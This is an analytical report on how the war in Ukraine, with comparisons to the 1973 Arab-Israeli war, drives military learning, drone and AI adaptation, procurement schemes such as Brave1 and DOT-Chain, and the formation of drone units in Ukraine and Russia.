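# Wars as laboratories for military AI: how battlefield experience shapes doctrine, procurement and the pace of change

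## What it means to learn from a war

Military learning is the process by which armed forces change how they fight, how they organise and what they buy in light of combat. Armies have long sent officers to watch other countries' wars, but what those officers learned could take a decade to change how an army fought. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, units on both sides have been changing their drones' radios, software and tactics within weeks, sometimes within days, and governments from Washington to Beijing have been studying the results while the fighting continues. Some of these changes involve artificial intelligence, such as software that steers a drone when its radio link fails or picks out a tank in hours of video. The wars in Gaza and Iran have added to this experience, but Ukraine is the main case.

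Doctrine is a military's official, written account of how its forces should fight. *Deciding What Has to Be Done* (Herbert, 1988), a history of one US Army manual, describes it as the approved, shared idea of warfare that underlies an army's training, organisation, tactics and weapons. Procurement is how a military chooses, tests and pays for equipment. Adaptation is change that a force makes during a war in response to what it meets there. It can happen without new doctrine or procurement, as when a drone crew swaps an antenna.

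### Who does the learning

The units doing the fighting learn fastest. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes Ukrainian workshops where technicians assemble drones, alter them on the spot and report back to the designers, and where the engineer and the soldier are increasingly the same person. The people in these workshops trade fixes in closed chat groups on Signal, Telegram and Discord.

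Ministries, headquarters, training schools and purchasing offices have to decide which of the many fixes made by individual units should reach everybody. They can get it wrong, and an army can then fail to learn what someone on its own side has already worked out. Schwennesen and colleagues describe how Aleksandr Barashkov, a Russian developer, saw in 2023 that drones needed encrypted radio links, before Ukraine had fitted them at scale, and helped build one. By Barashkov's own account, the Russian military's purchasing authorities derided it. The military kept relying on drones with badly configured civilian radios, and the Ukrainians set their jammers to exploit this weakness.

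Some states learn from wars only by watching them. In *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, describes this as a particular advantage for China, whose army can study Ukraine and the Middle East without having to fight. ISW also warns that an army under no pressure can easily stay as it was. Observers can also have trouble getting access. In 1855 the United States sent three officers to the Crimean War, and they lost valuable time waiting in neutral areas because commanders on both sides did not want them around. Ryan (2026), in *Fast Following*, estimates that lessons now travel within weeks, but still finds Western militaries slow to copy what works.

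The Crimean story comes from Brent Sterling's book on American observers of foreign wars, which Yang reviews in *Other People's Wars*. Sterling distinguishes drawing a lesson, which means reaching a valid insight about somebody else's war, from learning it, which requires an organisation to change its behaviour. By that standard, a military that produces reports on Ukraine has not learned from the war until a unit trains differently or a purchasing office buys something else.

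### The cycle, and a jammed drone

*Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026) makes much the same complaint about the present war. Buzzard led the American and NATO commands that support Ukrainian forces, and made more than 30 trips to Ukraine in two years. The Western allies have had attachés, liaison officers and lessons-learned teams following the war throughout, but in Buzzard's view observing a war is not enough to learn from it. Learning is a loop in which a force notices what is happening, works out why, changes its equipment, tactics, training or doctrine, tries the change in combat (or, in peacetime, in exercises and experiments), and starts again with the results.

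The loop is easiest to see in a small example, such as a crew flying FPV drones. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually flies into a target, and most depend on a radio link. Suppose the crew observes that it keeps losing drones over the same stretch of trench, and somebody learns that the Russians are jamming the frequency it uses. Jamming is a form of electronic warfare, which also includes deceiving or locating an enemy's radio and navigation signals. Engineers then change the frequency, replace the antenna or give the drone a different way to navigate. The drone goes back over the trench, and the Russians start looking for the new frequency. Hoagland (2026), in *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action*, reports that in many cases the drone was flying again within a day or two.

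The iteration cycle is the time between seeing a problem at the front and having a changed weapon, program or tactic in use there. Estimates vary widely. Hoagland puts it at a day or two. Schwennesen and colleagues cite a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who describes a weekly cycle, but also give an average of six months, which comes from the head of one company that makes sea drones. These people are probably timing different things, since changing an antenna is a different job from building a new boat. Hoagland also compares Ukraine with the United States, where even an urgent request can take up to a year to produce a first solution and two years to deploy in full. That comparison needs the same caution, because the US figures are for equipping a force and the Ukrainian figure is for getting a drone back in the air, but the gap is still enormous.

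Buzzard thinks the advantage goes to whichever side completes the loop faster, and Russia is going through it too. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian defence executives who said Russian forces once needed a month or more to respond to a Ukrainian innovation, but by about 2024 sometimes needed two or three days.

### The 1973 war and the 1976 manual

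The older, slower way to learn from a war is to study a foreign one and rewrite doctrine at home. The standard example is the American reaction to the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise, and Israel won but lost more than 800 armoured vehicles and 100 attack aircraft, according to Foreign Policy's *A Tale of Two Wars and the Pitfalls of Success* (2023). Egyptian infantry had crossed the Suez Canal with Soviet guided missiles, dug in behind the first ridge, and stopped Israeli tanks at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. Herbert notes that the two sides together lost more tanks and artillery than the US Army had in all of Europe. This alarmed an army that was just out of Vietnam and worried about a Soviet attack on Germany.

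The Army's chief of staff told its new Training and Doctrine Command to extract the war's lessons. A study team went to the Middle East and in July 1974 delivered a report on 162 separate issues. General William DePuy, who ran the command, feared that the report was too long to have much effect, so he drew his own conclusions from it and sent them directly to the Army's top leaders. He argued that modern weapons had made the battlefield far more lethal, that tanks were still decisive but only with infantry and artillery working beside them, and that the Army had to be ready to win its first battle against larger forces. Those conclusions drove the work that produced the 1976 edition of *FM 100-5, Operations*, the Army's main field manual.

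Less of this came from the war than one might think. Herbert traces most of DePuy's ideas to his service in the Second World War and in Europe afterwards, and shows that DePuy dismissed contrary evidence from Korea and Vietnam as aberrations. DePuy also wanted a doctrine he could use to justify the Army's next big programmes, because it had recently lost two, a helicopter and a tank, after failing to persuade the Pentagon and Congress that they were worth the money. Herbert calls the manual "at once a fighting doctrine and a procurement strategy", and thinks DePuy's reforms would have led to new doctrine even without the war, only later.

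General Donn Starry, who had helped to write the manual, took command of a corps in Europe and found that the manual offered no way to deal with the second and third waves of a Soviet attack. Other officers thought it too mechanical and too reliant on firepower. Tovy notes in *Manifestations of the Egyptian Army's Actions in the US Army's 1976 Edition* that the manual ranked defence above attack and firepower above manoeuvre, although the Israelis had not fought that way and had kept attacking even on the defensive. In 1982 the Army replaced the manual with a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, which also drew on Starry's study of the Israelis. Yang presents this doctrine as a rare success in learning from a foreign war.

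So one war influenced two quite different doctrines within six years. The difference came mostly from who was studying the war and how they saw the Soviet army. Sterling finds in case after case that existing preferences shaped the lessons militaries drew. In the 1930s the US Army's airmen ignored German air support for ground troops in Spain because they were focused on strategic bombing. ISW suspects something similar in China now, where the army had backed AI-controlled drone swarms before 2022 and sees the war in Ukraine as confirmation, although swarms have played little part there.

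### What the AI does

AI has four main uses in the current wars. Navigation software lets a drone find its way when jamming blocks satellite signals, for instance by comparing what its camera sees with a stored map. Terminal guidance keeps a drone on its target in the last part of its flight, after a person has chosen the target. Detection software scans drone video and marks possible targets. Autonomy Global's *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons* cites a Ukrainian defence ministry figure of tens of thousands of frontline video feeds a month. Decision-support systems sort information and propose targets or plans to a commander.

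Most of these systems keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each use of force. CSIS found that AI in Ukraine around 2024 was largely experimental and confined to supporting roles. Schwennesen and colleagues worry less that software will take over the decision than that the person's part will shrink to a confirmation made in seconds.

AI is only one way to deal with radio jamming. AI terminal guidance is attractive because it lets a drone finish the last stretch of its attack without a radio link. But both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which avoids radio jamming without AI.

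### Is a war a laboratory?

Many writers describe wars as laboratories. Herbert wrote that the 1973 war gave the US Army "a laboratory experiment in conventional warfare". Schwennesen and colleagues call Ukraine a real-time laboratory, and Cheung (2026), in *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow*, calls it a live-fire one. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, say that China is using the drone war as a military laboratory. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ukraine's battle-tested tech* (2024), from a Canadian disarmament group, uses "testing ground" instead. Writers tend to use "laboratory" when discussing what outsiders gain from a war.

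A war supplies a real opponent, which no exercise does properly. In 2025 Ukrainian drone operators did so well against a NATO formation at an exercise in Estonia that the result began to shape Western thinking, until analysts pointed out that the exercise had far fewer drones in the air than the real front. War also shows quickly whether weapons work. Frontline units told Schwennesen and colleagues that the Switchblade, an American attack drone, was "not up to the job", and jamming caused similar trouble for satellite-guided Western shells and rockets. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, cites the head of a Ukrainian robotics firm as saying that the build-your-own drone kits that flooded the front in 2024 were poorly trained and failed fast.

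But war lacks the controls of an experiment. If a unit loses fewer drones after a software update, the cause may be the update, better weather or the departure of a Russian jamming team. A crew under fire has little reason to fly the old version alongside the new one to find out. The record is also skewed, because footage of hits spreads more widely than footage of misses. Ukraine's long-range drone strikes have produced dramatic footage, yet a December 2025 assessment by the British institute RUSI found that fewer than one in ten of the munitions reached their targets.

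The enemy also reacts to being studied. Before 2024, Russian troops brought down large numbers of FPV drones by jamming the link that carries the pilot's commands. In spring 2024, Ukrainian programmers spread new radio software that encrypts the link and changes its frequency, and jamming the link no longer brought the drones down. The Russians then switched to jamming the video signal. Even a careful study of Russian jamming finished in early 2024 would have been out of date within months.

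A government can agree to try out a foreign company's drone on its own front, but the conscripts and villagers beneath it have not consented to the test. A medical trial run without its subjects' consent would be a scandal.

Buzzard writes that Ukraine is "not a laboratory for the West" but a sovereign nation fighting for its survival, and that it solves its problems because it has to. Buzzard still wants Western armies to test equipment with Ukraine, treat battlefield data as a strategic resource and use the war to decide which capabilities to pursue. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because Buzzard is objecting to the idea that the war exists for the observers' benefit. Still, an army that sends its own weapons to be tried at the front is closer to running an experiment than one that reads reports.

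### Four views

Some want peacetime armies to buy and change equipment at close to Ukraine's wartime pace. Sceptics distrust the lessons of any single war and would not rebuild an army around the war in Ukraine. Advocates of restraint object to using battlefields to try out and improve AI weapons, and want limits on it. Others accept the speed and think it can be safe if testing and legal checks keep up with the weapons.

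They part on four questions:

1. Do the lessons of one war hold in another, with different ground, distances and enemies?
2. Does war advance AI itself, or does it mainly spread the use of AI that already exists?
3. Does learning from the battlefield feed an arms race, as each state answers what the others have picked up?
4. Can testing, legal review and treaties keep up with weapons that change every few weeks?

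## How combat experience becomes new weapons and software in Ukraine and Russia

A Ukrainian drone crew can often get around Russian jamming within days, but getting the same fix to every other crew takes longer, which gives the Russians time to work on a countermeasure. Someone has to report the problem, an engineer has to change a part or a program, a unit has to try the result, the defence ministry has to approve it, and someone has to pay for it.

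### From the trench to the contract

CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, a 2025 study based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials, describes what a soldier can do when a drone's radio frequencies are out of date. A soldier who knows somebody at the manufacturer can send a message. Otherwise, the soldier tells the commander, who may add the complaint to others and pass it up the chain. In the traditional purchasing system, such complaints almost never reached the manufacturer, and some that did had lost the detail an engineer would need. Personal contacts are quicker, but no brigade can keep up with hundreds of manufacturers while fighting. Many units stuck with suppliers they knew and never heard about better equipment.

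The ministry planned to fix this with a form in Army+, a phone app that more than 800,000 service members already used for things like leave requests. The soldier would enter the drone's serial number, pick the fault from a list and describe what happened, and the report would go straight to the manufacturer. The form did not exist yet when CSIS did its interviews, but the app's surveys had already led to at least one software change. After soldiers complained about the secure chat in Delta, the program that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield, the ministry's developers improved the chat.

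How long the engineering takes depends on what is wrong. In CFR's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* (2026), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says Ukraine updates its software in six-week cycles. Those are probably scheduled releases, whereas Hoagland reports emergency repairs that take a day or two. A fault found just after a release could wait six weeks for the next one.

The modified drone then goes to a frontline unit, which flies it against real jamming. In the US Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) writes that commercial technology reaches combat use in a matter of weeks when it goes through Brave1, the Ukrainian government's agency for defence start-ups.

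Next, the defence ministry codifies the model, registering it and authorising its supply to the armed forces. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026) gives the most widely repeated figure, 413 systems in the first half of 2026, over 30% more than in the same months of 2025. That figure comes from the ministry and covers only aircraft, although people sometimes quote it for uncrewed systems in general. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026) gives a later count of 565 Ukrainian-made drone systems for the first eight months, plus 86 ground robots and 64 systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine approves more than 500 drone models for service in a year* (2026) reports that the ministry approved a little over 550 drone models in all of 2025.

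These figures count approvals and don't measure how long manufacturers wait for them. They also include modernised versions of older models, so not all 565 approvals were for new designs. Укрінформ's *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин* reported that the government simplified codification for Ukrainian-made drones, electronic warfare equipment and explosives in November 2026, so it evidently still thought the process was too slow or too complicated.

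In the traditional procurement route, units estimate their needs for the year, the General Staff merges the requests, the ministry trims them to fit the budget, and the Defence Procurement Agency holds tenders. Large orders get good prices but can take months, and by then the specification may be out of date. For FPV drones, the agency has loosened the process a little by asking for a given range or payload instead of a named model, which lets newer designs compete.

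The cabinet also gave nearly 700 military units their own procurement budgets. These units can deal directly with manufacturers, both to buy equipment and to report problems with it. CSIS found that this left the forces with a lot of incompatible equipment. One government-backed online market listed more than 550 types of uncrewed system in 2025, and many of them could not share data with Delta. The ministry lost track of what its forces were using, and small manufacturers could not predict demand well enough to expand.

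DOT-Chain Defence, an online store that the procurement agency launched in July 2025, is meant to preserve units' freedom of choice without the disorder. The agency signs an open contract with a manufacturer, which sets a maximum quantity but doesn't oblige anyone to buy it. Units then order from the catalogue, the manufacturer ships directly to them, and the agency pays on delivery. The pilot covered 12 brigades. By October 2026, more than 500 combat units were ordering from the store, and it handled one in five of the drones the agency bought, according to Mukhina's *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (2026). h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) lists more than 1,800 items in the catalogue and gives average delivery times of eight days for items in stock and a month and a half for pre-orders.

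The published figures add up to about seven weeks for a fix to reach a new unit if it waits six weeks for a software release and then ships from stock, and more than twelve weeks if it ships on pre-order. Neither total includes the trial or codification. By 2024, Russian forces sometimes needed only two or three days to respond to a Ukrainian change. This gap is one reason both armies put so much into software. Developers can update drones that a unit already has, without a new purchase.

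### Brave1 and the points system

Brave1 exists to get small companies through this process. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the French institute Ifri, describes it as the main way in for more than 2,000 start-ups and smaller firms. Brave1 gives grants, finds investors, helps with NATO's equipment codes and connects firms with the state's buyers. It also runs an online market where units can compare equipment. Ground robots cost from about $3,000 for a simple carrier to more than $100,000 for one that can haul supplies, scout and shoot, according to prices the Ifri researchers took partly from that market.

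None of this guarantees a sale. The government can afford only about a third of what Ukraine's arms industry could make.

In July 2025 Ukraine launched "Test in Ukraine", a scheme that invites Western manufacturers to try their systems in combat. Ruzic says it can validate a system within six months. The German drone maker Quantum Systems, the American software company Palantir and dozens of start-ups have put AI-enabled drones through Brave1's process. Foreign firms can test against a real enemy and learn quickly whether their systems work, while Ukraine gets an early look at equipment that might help it. But a company that tests in Ukraine still has to sell to its own defence ministry. The scheme sits outside the Pentagon's normal purchasing channels, according to Ruzic, so a good result at the front does not trigger a US contract.

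Ukrainian units can also earn equipment through a programme called Army of Drones Bonus, which gives them points for each confirmed strike to spend on drones and other gear. In December 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said that units had bought 160 ground robots this way (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes*).

The ministry awards points for whatever it most wants destroyed, provided that somebody can verify the hit, and it can change the point values quickly. On 4 December 2026 it announced that short-range air defence units would get five times as many points for downing one of Russia's new jet-powered drones as for a slower, propeller-driven one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

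This points scheme could go wrong in several ways. A burning vehicle is good proof of a hit, but a week of reconnaissance or a jammer that prevents an attack may leave a unit with nothing to submit. Two units can claim the same hit, and a crew short of points may be tempted to strike a wreck again. Points also go to units that already have good drones and plenty of targets, though a badly equipped unit might need the equipment more. Some people will also find it grotesque for an army to run a rewards scheme for killing.

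Defenders of the scheme can reasonably answer some of these objections. Verification should catch the worst cheating, and if crews are chasing the wrong targets, the ministry can change the points each target earns. The alternative is to rely on officials working from annual spreadsheets and commanders who happen to know a manufacturer, and a crew that has flown a drone in combat is a better judge of it than either. These replies deal with waste better than with fairness, and they don't address the moral objection. A unit with poor equipment and few hits still needs some other way to get drones, which is a good argument for keeping points as a bonus on top of ordinary supply.

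### Jamming, cable and software

The longest exchange of measures and countermeasures in this war concerns the link between a drone and its pilot. In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian troops used commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers that reduced the drones' range, but by the autumn Ukrainian crews had strengthened their signals enough to regain that range and slightly more.

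FPV drones arrived in large numbers in early 2023. They could hit vehicles, which made them much more worth jamming than drones that could only observe. During that year, jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a vehicle or a soldier could carry. Russian electronic warfare also degraded other weapons. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

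Fibre-optic cable was a more drastic response to jamming than the Ukrainian radio software of spring 2024. A drone controlled by cable gives the enemy no signal to jam or trace, but it is heavier, slower and harder to fly. Ukrainians experimented with the idea from 2022 but struggled to make the drones in quantity. The Russians saw the idea and built up production from November 2024. Their cable drones typically fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reportedly fly 50 or more.

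To stop cable drones, troops on both sides had to fall back on physical defences such as barriers, guns and other drones. Kostiuk and colleagues write in their summary that the cable made the electronic arms race "obsolete", but later say that it only partly neutralised the equipment. The second claim must be closer to the truth, because both armies still fly large numbers of radio-controlled drones and units still need jammers against them.

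Terminal guidance developed alongside the cable to get around the same problem. In 2024 more drones began to carry simple aiming software, and even those with modest programs hit moving vehicles and dug-in positions more often than drones steered by hand. By early 2025 Ukrainian units were flying the Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance funded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring, Ruzic reports. Russian specialists took captured ones apart and praised the quality of the components. The more widely a new weapon is used, the more chances the enemy has to capture and study it.

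Over the same period, the share of casualties caused by drones rose from under 10% to more than 70%, by Ifri's count. Production grew from tens of thousands of drones a year to millions between 2023 and 2025, and that alone would have raised casualties, so the increase shouldn't be credited to cables or AI in particular.

### What a delay costs

A fix is worth less the longer it takes to reach a unit, because the enemy eventually counters it. Suppose, for illustration, that a change to a drone works for 12 weeks after its first use at the front. The share of the benefit a unit loses is the delay divided by those 12 weeks, so a unit that gets the change 6 weeks late loses half. On that assumption, a unit that waits eight days for a DOT-Chain delivery loses about a tenth of the benefit, and one that waits a month and a half for a pre-order loses more than half.

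Two hypothetical armies each have 100 drone units that need the same fix. In the first, 30 units have it after 2 weeks, but it spreads no further. In the second, headquarters takes 6 weeks to decide and then equips 90 units at once. Over 12 weeks, the first army gets 30 × 10 = 300 unit-weeks of use from the fix. The second gets 90 × 6 = 540, or 80% more, despite starting 4 weeks later.

If the enemy finds a counter after only 7 weeks, the first army gets 30 × 5 = 150 unit-weeks and the second gets 90 × 1 = 90, so the quick army does better. The two are equal if the fix lasts 8 weeks. This comparison leaves out a good deal, including that wide use gives the enemy more wreckage to study and probably shortens the fix's life. But it suggests that whether an army should be quick or thorough depends on how long the fix will last.

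### Quick invention and slow, uniform spread

*Early in the War, Moscow Struggled to Shift Gears*, an essay from early 2024, argued that two years into the war, Ukraine was better at inventing things at the front and Russia was better at making inventions standard. Russian officers were reluctant to report failure, and decisions came from the top, so lessons moved up slowly. Once headquarters accepted a lesson, it could order the whole army and its factories to apply it. Ukrainian units often reported lessons to higher headquarters but didn't share them enough with each other.

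The essay's most telling example is the metal cage that Russian troops put on their vehicles. After losing many trucks on the road to Kyiv in 2022, they began adding makeshift armour to the replacements, and this developed into cages that set off or block an incoming weapon before it reaches the vehicle. In 2023 Russian commanders issued instructions on how to build the cages and fit them to trucks, artillery and armoured vehicles. The cages were standard equipment about a year after crews first improvised the armour, and Russia went on to offer them on vehicles for export.

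Fibre-optic drones fit the pattern, and the toy calculation helps explain why Russia did well with them. Ukrainians had the idea about two years earlier, but jamming doesn't work on drones controlled by cable, so the advantage lasted long enough to favour whichever side could build the most. A new radio frequency may stay useful for only weeks or days, so Ukraine's habit of fixing things locally helps more in that case.

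A centralised system can also spread a mistake, as Russia's did when it passed over Barashkov's encrypted radio. In Ukraine, where hundreds of units buy for themselves, a bad decision by one office would have done less damage.

More recent evidence complicates the contrast. Horowitz wrote in September 2026 that Ukraine is "out-adopting" Russia. By adoption he means repair networks, update cycles and command arrangements, which Ukraine was supposed to be bad at. The growth of DOT-Chain from 12 brigades to more than 500 units in fifteen months supports this, though units that place orders through it are not necessarily sharing lessons.

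Russia has also become quicker to adapt. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) says that Russia has copied Ukrainian drone innovations and in some cases outpaced them. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia has rapidly reworked the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed long-range attack drone, since acquiring the design in 2022. Its record on larger changes is mixed. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* finds that Russia has made its lessons about reconnaissance and targeting permanent, while RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* contrasts its flexible tactics with the rigid way it runs whole operations. Russia is no longer slow to learn in general, but it may still be slow when learning requires officers to tell a general that the plan is failing.

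### The Army War College comparison and the Lancet

Ruzic compares these two systems with those of the West and China by what each is built to do well. Western procurement aims at compliance, so weapons must be reliable, lawful and fully documented before troops get them, and programmes commonly take five to ten years. Russia tests weapons by using them and corrects them afterwards. Ruzic describes China's system as combining strong civilian industry with quick state decisions, but infers much of this from exercises and published doctrine because the institutions are opaque. Ruzic puts Ukraine in a separate category and thinks peacetime states can borrow parts of its system, such as engineers who work alongside units, but cannot copy the whole, because it depends on donations, volunteers and a tolerance for risk that only a threat to national survival produces.

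The main evidence comes from the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area until its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Each costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers recorded roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, many against artillery, radars and air defence launchers worth millions. The manufacturer, ZALA, hears directly from the crews who fly it and responds to complaints about range or explosive power within weeks. Ruzic also puts the adaptation cycles of America's adversaries at 6 to 18 months, which presumably refers to larger changes.

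Russia claims that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets. This figure deserves little trust because Russia is reporting on its own weapon, and trackers can only count strikes that leave a public trace. But Ruzic's argument about cost doesn't depend much on the figure. At the claimed rate, each hit costs about $39,000 to $45,000. If only a quarter of Lancets hit, each hit costs $120,000 to $140,000, still far less than a radar worth several million dollars. However, a hit may only damage the target, and these estimates exclude the cost of the reconnaissance drone that found it.

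Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by this sort of measure, the cost of each confirmed effect. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs a tenth of that. The comparison is skewed toward the munition because it assumes that the munition never misses, and it leaves out the surveillance the Reaper does between strikes and any targets it may destroy later. Cost per effect would still be useful as one measure among several, because it would show when an expensive weapon is no longer worth its price.

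The article's larger claim, that constraint itself made Russia's weapons more lethal, is harder to accept. Russia built the Lancet under sanctions, but with smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules for its targeting software. Perhaps shortages forced ZALA to keep the design simple and cheap, or perhaps any company in direct contact with its users and with a war to supply would have done the same without sanctions. Ruzic concedes that scarcity can also make weapons worse. The more useful lesson seems to be the direct contact between crews and engineers, which a rich country could copy.

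### The rapid iteration trap

Ukraine's interceptor drones show what fast iteration can do and where it stops working. In late 2022 Russia began sending large numbers of the Geran-2, a propeller-driven attack drone cheap enough to use up Ukraine's expensive air defence missiles. From around 2024 Ukrainian engineers adapted first-person-view (FPV) drone technology to chase and hit it in the air. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a November 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast, dates the first recorded kill to May 2025, seven months after the test of an interceptor called the Sting. By September interceptors could bring down 150 drones from a single salvo of 800.

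The Russians also kept changing the Geran-2. They added better radio links, new warheads, rear-facing cameras to help it dodge interceptors, and cheap decoys to fly beside it. The Ukrainians responded by making their interceptors faster and higher-flying. Up to this point, the contest followed the familiar pattern of each side improving its drones every few weeks or months.

In early 2026 Russia began fielding a family of small jet-powered cruise missiles. *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced* (Hoffmann, 2026) describes them as combining the speed of expensive cruise missiles with the affordability of drones. Russia has launched thousands of them this year, with a steep rise in August and September. Tollast writes that Ukraine's cheap interceptors have little chance of catching them. Much of Ukraine's work on air defence had gone into improving those interceptors, which were built for slower targets.

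Each round of improvement starts from the weapon an army already has and the threat it can already see, so a force can win round after round and still be unprepared when the enemy fields a different kind of weapon. Tollast thinks Russia's jet drones came out of an industrial strategy that took years, though many observers took them for another case of quick adaptation. He also thinks quick adaptation at the front depends on engineering skills a country has to build long beforehand.

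In early 2025, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms saw that Russia was about to jump several cycles ahead, but nobody acted on their warning. The inaction was understandable, even if it looks like a mistake in hindsight. Russia was launching about 1,000 Gerans a week that March, and engineers could fairly have been blamed for neglecting those to prepare for a missile that had not yet appeared in numbers. A more reasonable criticism is that Ukraine had so little capacity left to prepare for the next threat. Tollast does not say that Ukraine's approach has failed, and notes that most NATO armies would still be evaluating a modified piece of equipment after battlefield conditions had changed.

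By September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, was giving the country about six months to prepare for Russia's shift to these missiles, according to NV's *Russia bets on cheap, fast cruise missiles, expert warns* (2026). December's fivefold points give air defence crews a strong reason to target the missiles, but the crews still need an interceptor that can catch one.

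## Drone units, deployment procedures and doctrine

Even a better interceptor drone needs a crew that can fly it, a commander who knows where to send it and someone to keep it supplied. In 2022 few Ukrainian or Russian drone crews had the skills, direction and supplies they needed. Many were volunteers, or ordinary soldiers who had taught themselves to fly commercial drones. Ukraine and Russia now each have a separate military branch for uncrewed systems, and each country is still debating who should command that branch's crews.

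### Ukraine's path from volunteers to a branch

Robert Brovdi, better known by the call sign Magyar, was a businessman who joined up in 2022 and formed a small group that flew drones to find targets. The group grew into a company, a battalion, a regiment and finally the 414th Brigade. Brovdi has commanded Ukraine's drone branch since June 2025.

In 2023 Ukraine's army began forming strike-drone companies inside ordinary brigades. In February 2024 Ukraine made the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) a separate branch, as Euromaidan Press notes. *Organisational Evolution and Strategic Adaptation* (Molloy, 2026) explains why improvised crews were not enough. Most armies consist of branches such as infantry, armour and artillery, which treat drones as add-ons. Molloy expects drones in such an army to be under-used or to add to the confusion. An improvised crew also struggles to get spare parts or replace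 a lost pilot, because it doesn't officially exist.

Ukraine was also running out of infantry, so drones had to cover the gaps in the front line. Livingstone reported in *'We don't have infantry'* (February 2026) that frontline units often had only 50% to 60% of their intended personnel, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

The main reform of 2025 was Drone Line, which used five drone regiments and brigades to reinforce the brigades holding the front. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) says the goal was to extend the "kill zone" from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the forward Russian troops. In this zone, drones can hit almost anything that moves. The Drone Line units began in the Ground Forces and later moved to the USF.

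Ukraine has kept adding drone organisations. By September 2026 it was forming its second new drone brigade of the year, according to unofficial sources cited in *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026). In October the Ground Forces presented their own "Drone Forces". Andrii Ostapenko, who heads the Ground Forces' uncrewed systems directorate, said this was a way of tying many existing units into one system, not a new branch, Укрінформ reported. Ukraine therefore has an elite drone branch and, separately, many drone crews inside its ordinary brigades.

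In June 2026 Brovdi said that the elite USF made up only 2.5% of the armed forces but had caused about a third of Russian losses over the previous year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). In armed forces of 800,000 to 900,000 people, 2.5% is 20,000 to 22,500. Brovdi's figures for May are consistent with his claim about losses. Ukrainian drone units hit 19,203 Russian soldiers in the first 19 days of that month, and the USF hit just over 6,000 of them, UNITED24 Media (2026) reported. All these figures come from Brovdi, who wants to double the USF's share of personnel to 5%, but even by his count, drone crews in ordinary brigades and other services hit about twice as many soldiers as the USF did.

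USF units can support a ground unit directly, but they don't normally take orders from the corps commander whose sector they are flying in. FPRI's analysts say this can cause friction. A corps commander may, for example, want every drone over one road on the morning of an attack, while a nearby USF crew has orders to hunt radars. On 6 December 2026 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said he supported the principle of a single commander for all forces in an area but would keep the existing system, because the units had settled their misunderstandings about who was doing what. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine is also replacing a temporary centre for planning deep strikes with a permanent command. Drapatyi explained that the people working there would no longer have to worry about who might replace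 them.

### Rubikon and Russia's drone troops

Russian drone crews began just as informally. ISW's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* describes operators who flew drones in addition to their official duties, which could include joining infantry assaults. Most of their training came from volunteer organisations, and some units had far better equipment than others.

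Andrei Belousov became Russia's defence minister in 2024 and set up the Rubikon Centre for Advanced Unmanned Technologies that August. FPRI's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), by the former US marine Rob Lee and the Ukrainian marine Dmytro Putiata, describes it as a single organisation for research, procurement, training and combat. Rubikon had priority for funding and paid its specialists at special forces rates. It could also take the best crews straight from frontline units, according to Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia's Rubikon Center*, which summarises Lee and Putiata's research. Its engineers, who are under the same command as its pilots, write software, work on computer vision and take captured equipment apart.

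Rubikon grew from about 1,450 people in spring 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Roughly 175 of them work at headquarters, 270 in research and 700 in training, which leaves nearly 3,900 at the front.

Rubikon became prominent in the Russian region of Kursk, part of which Ukraine had seized in August 2024. Russia had several good drone units there, but Lee told RFE/RL that Rubikon was the main one and that the units' attacks on Ukrainian supply routes were a key reason Russia retook nearly all the region in February and March 2025. By the end of that year, the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reported that Ukraine had in effect lost its advantage in drones.

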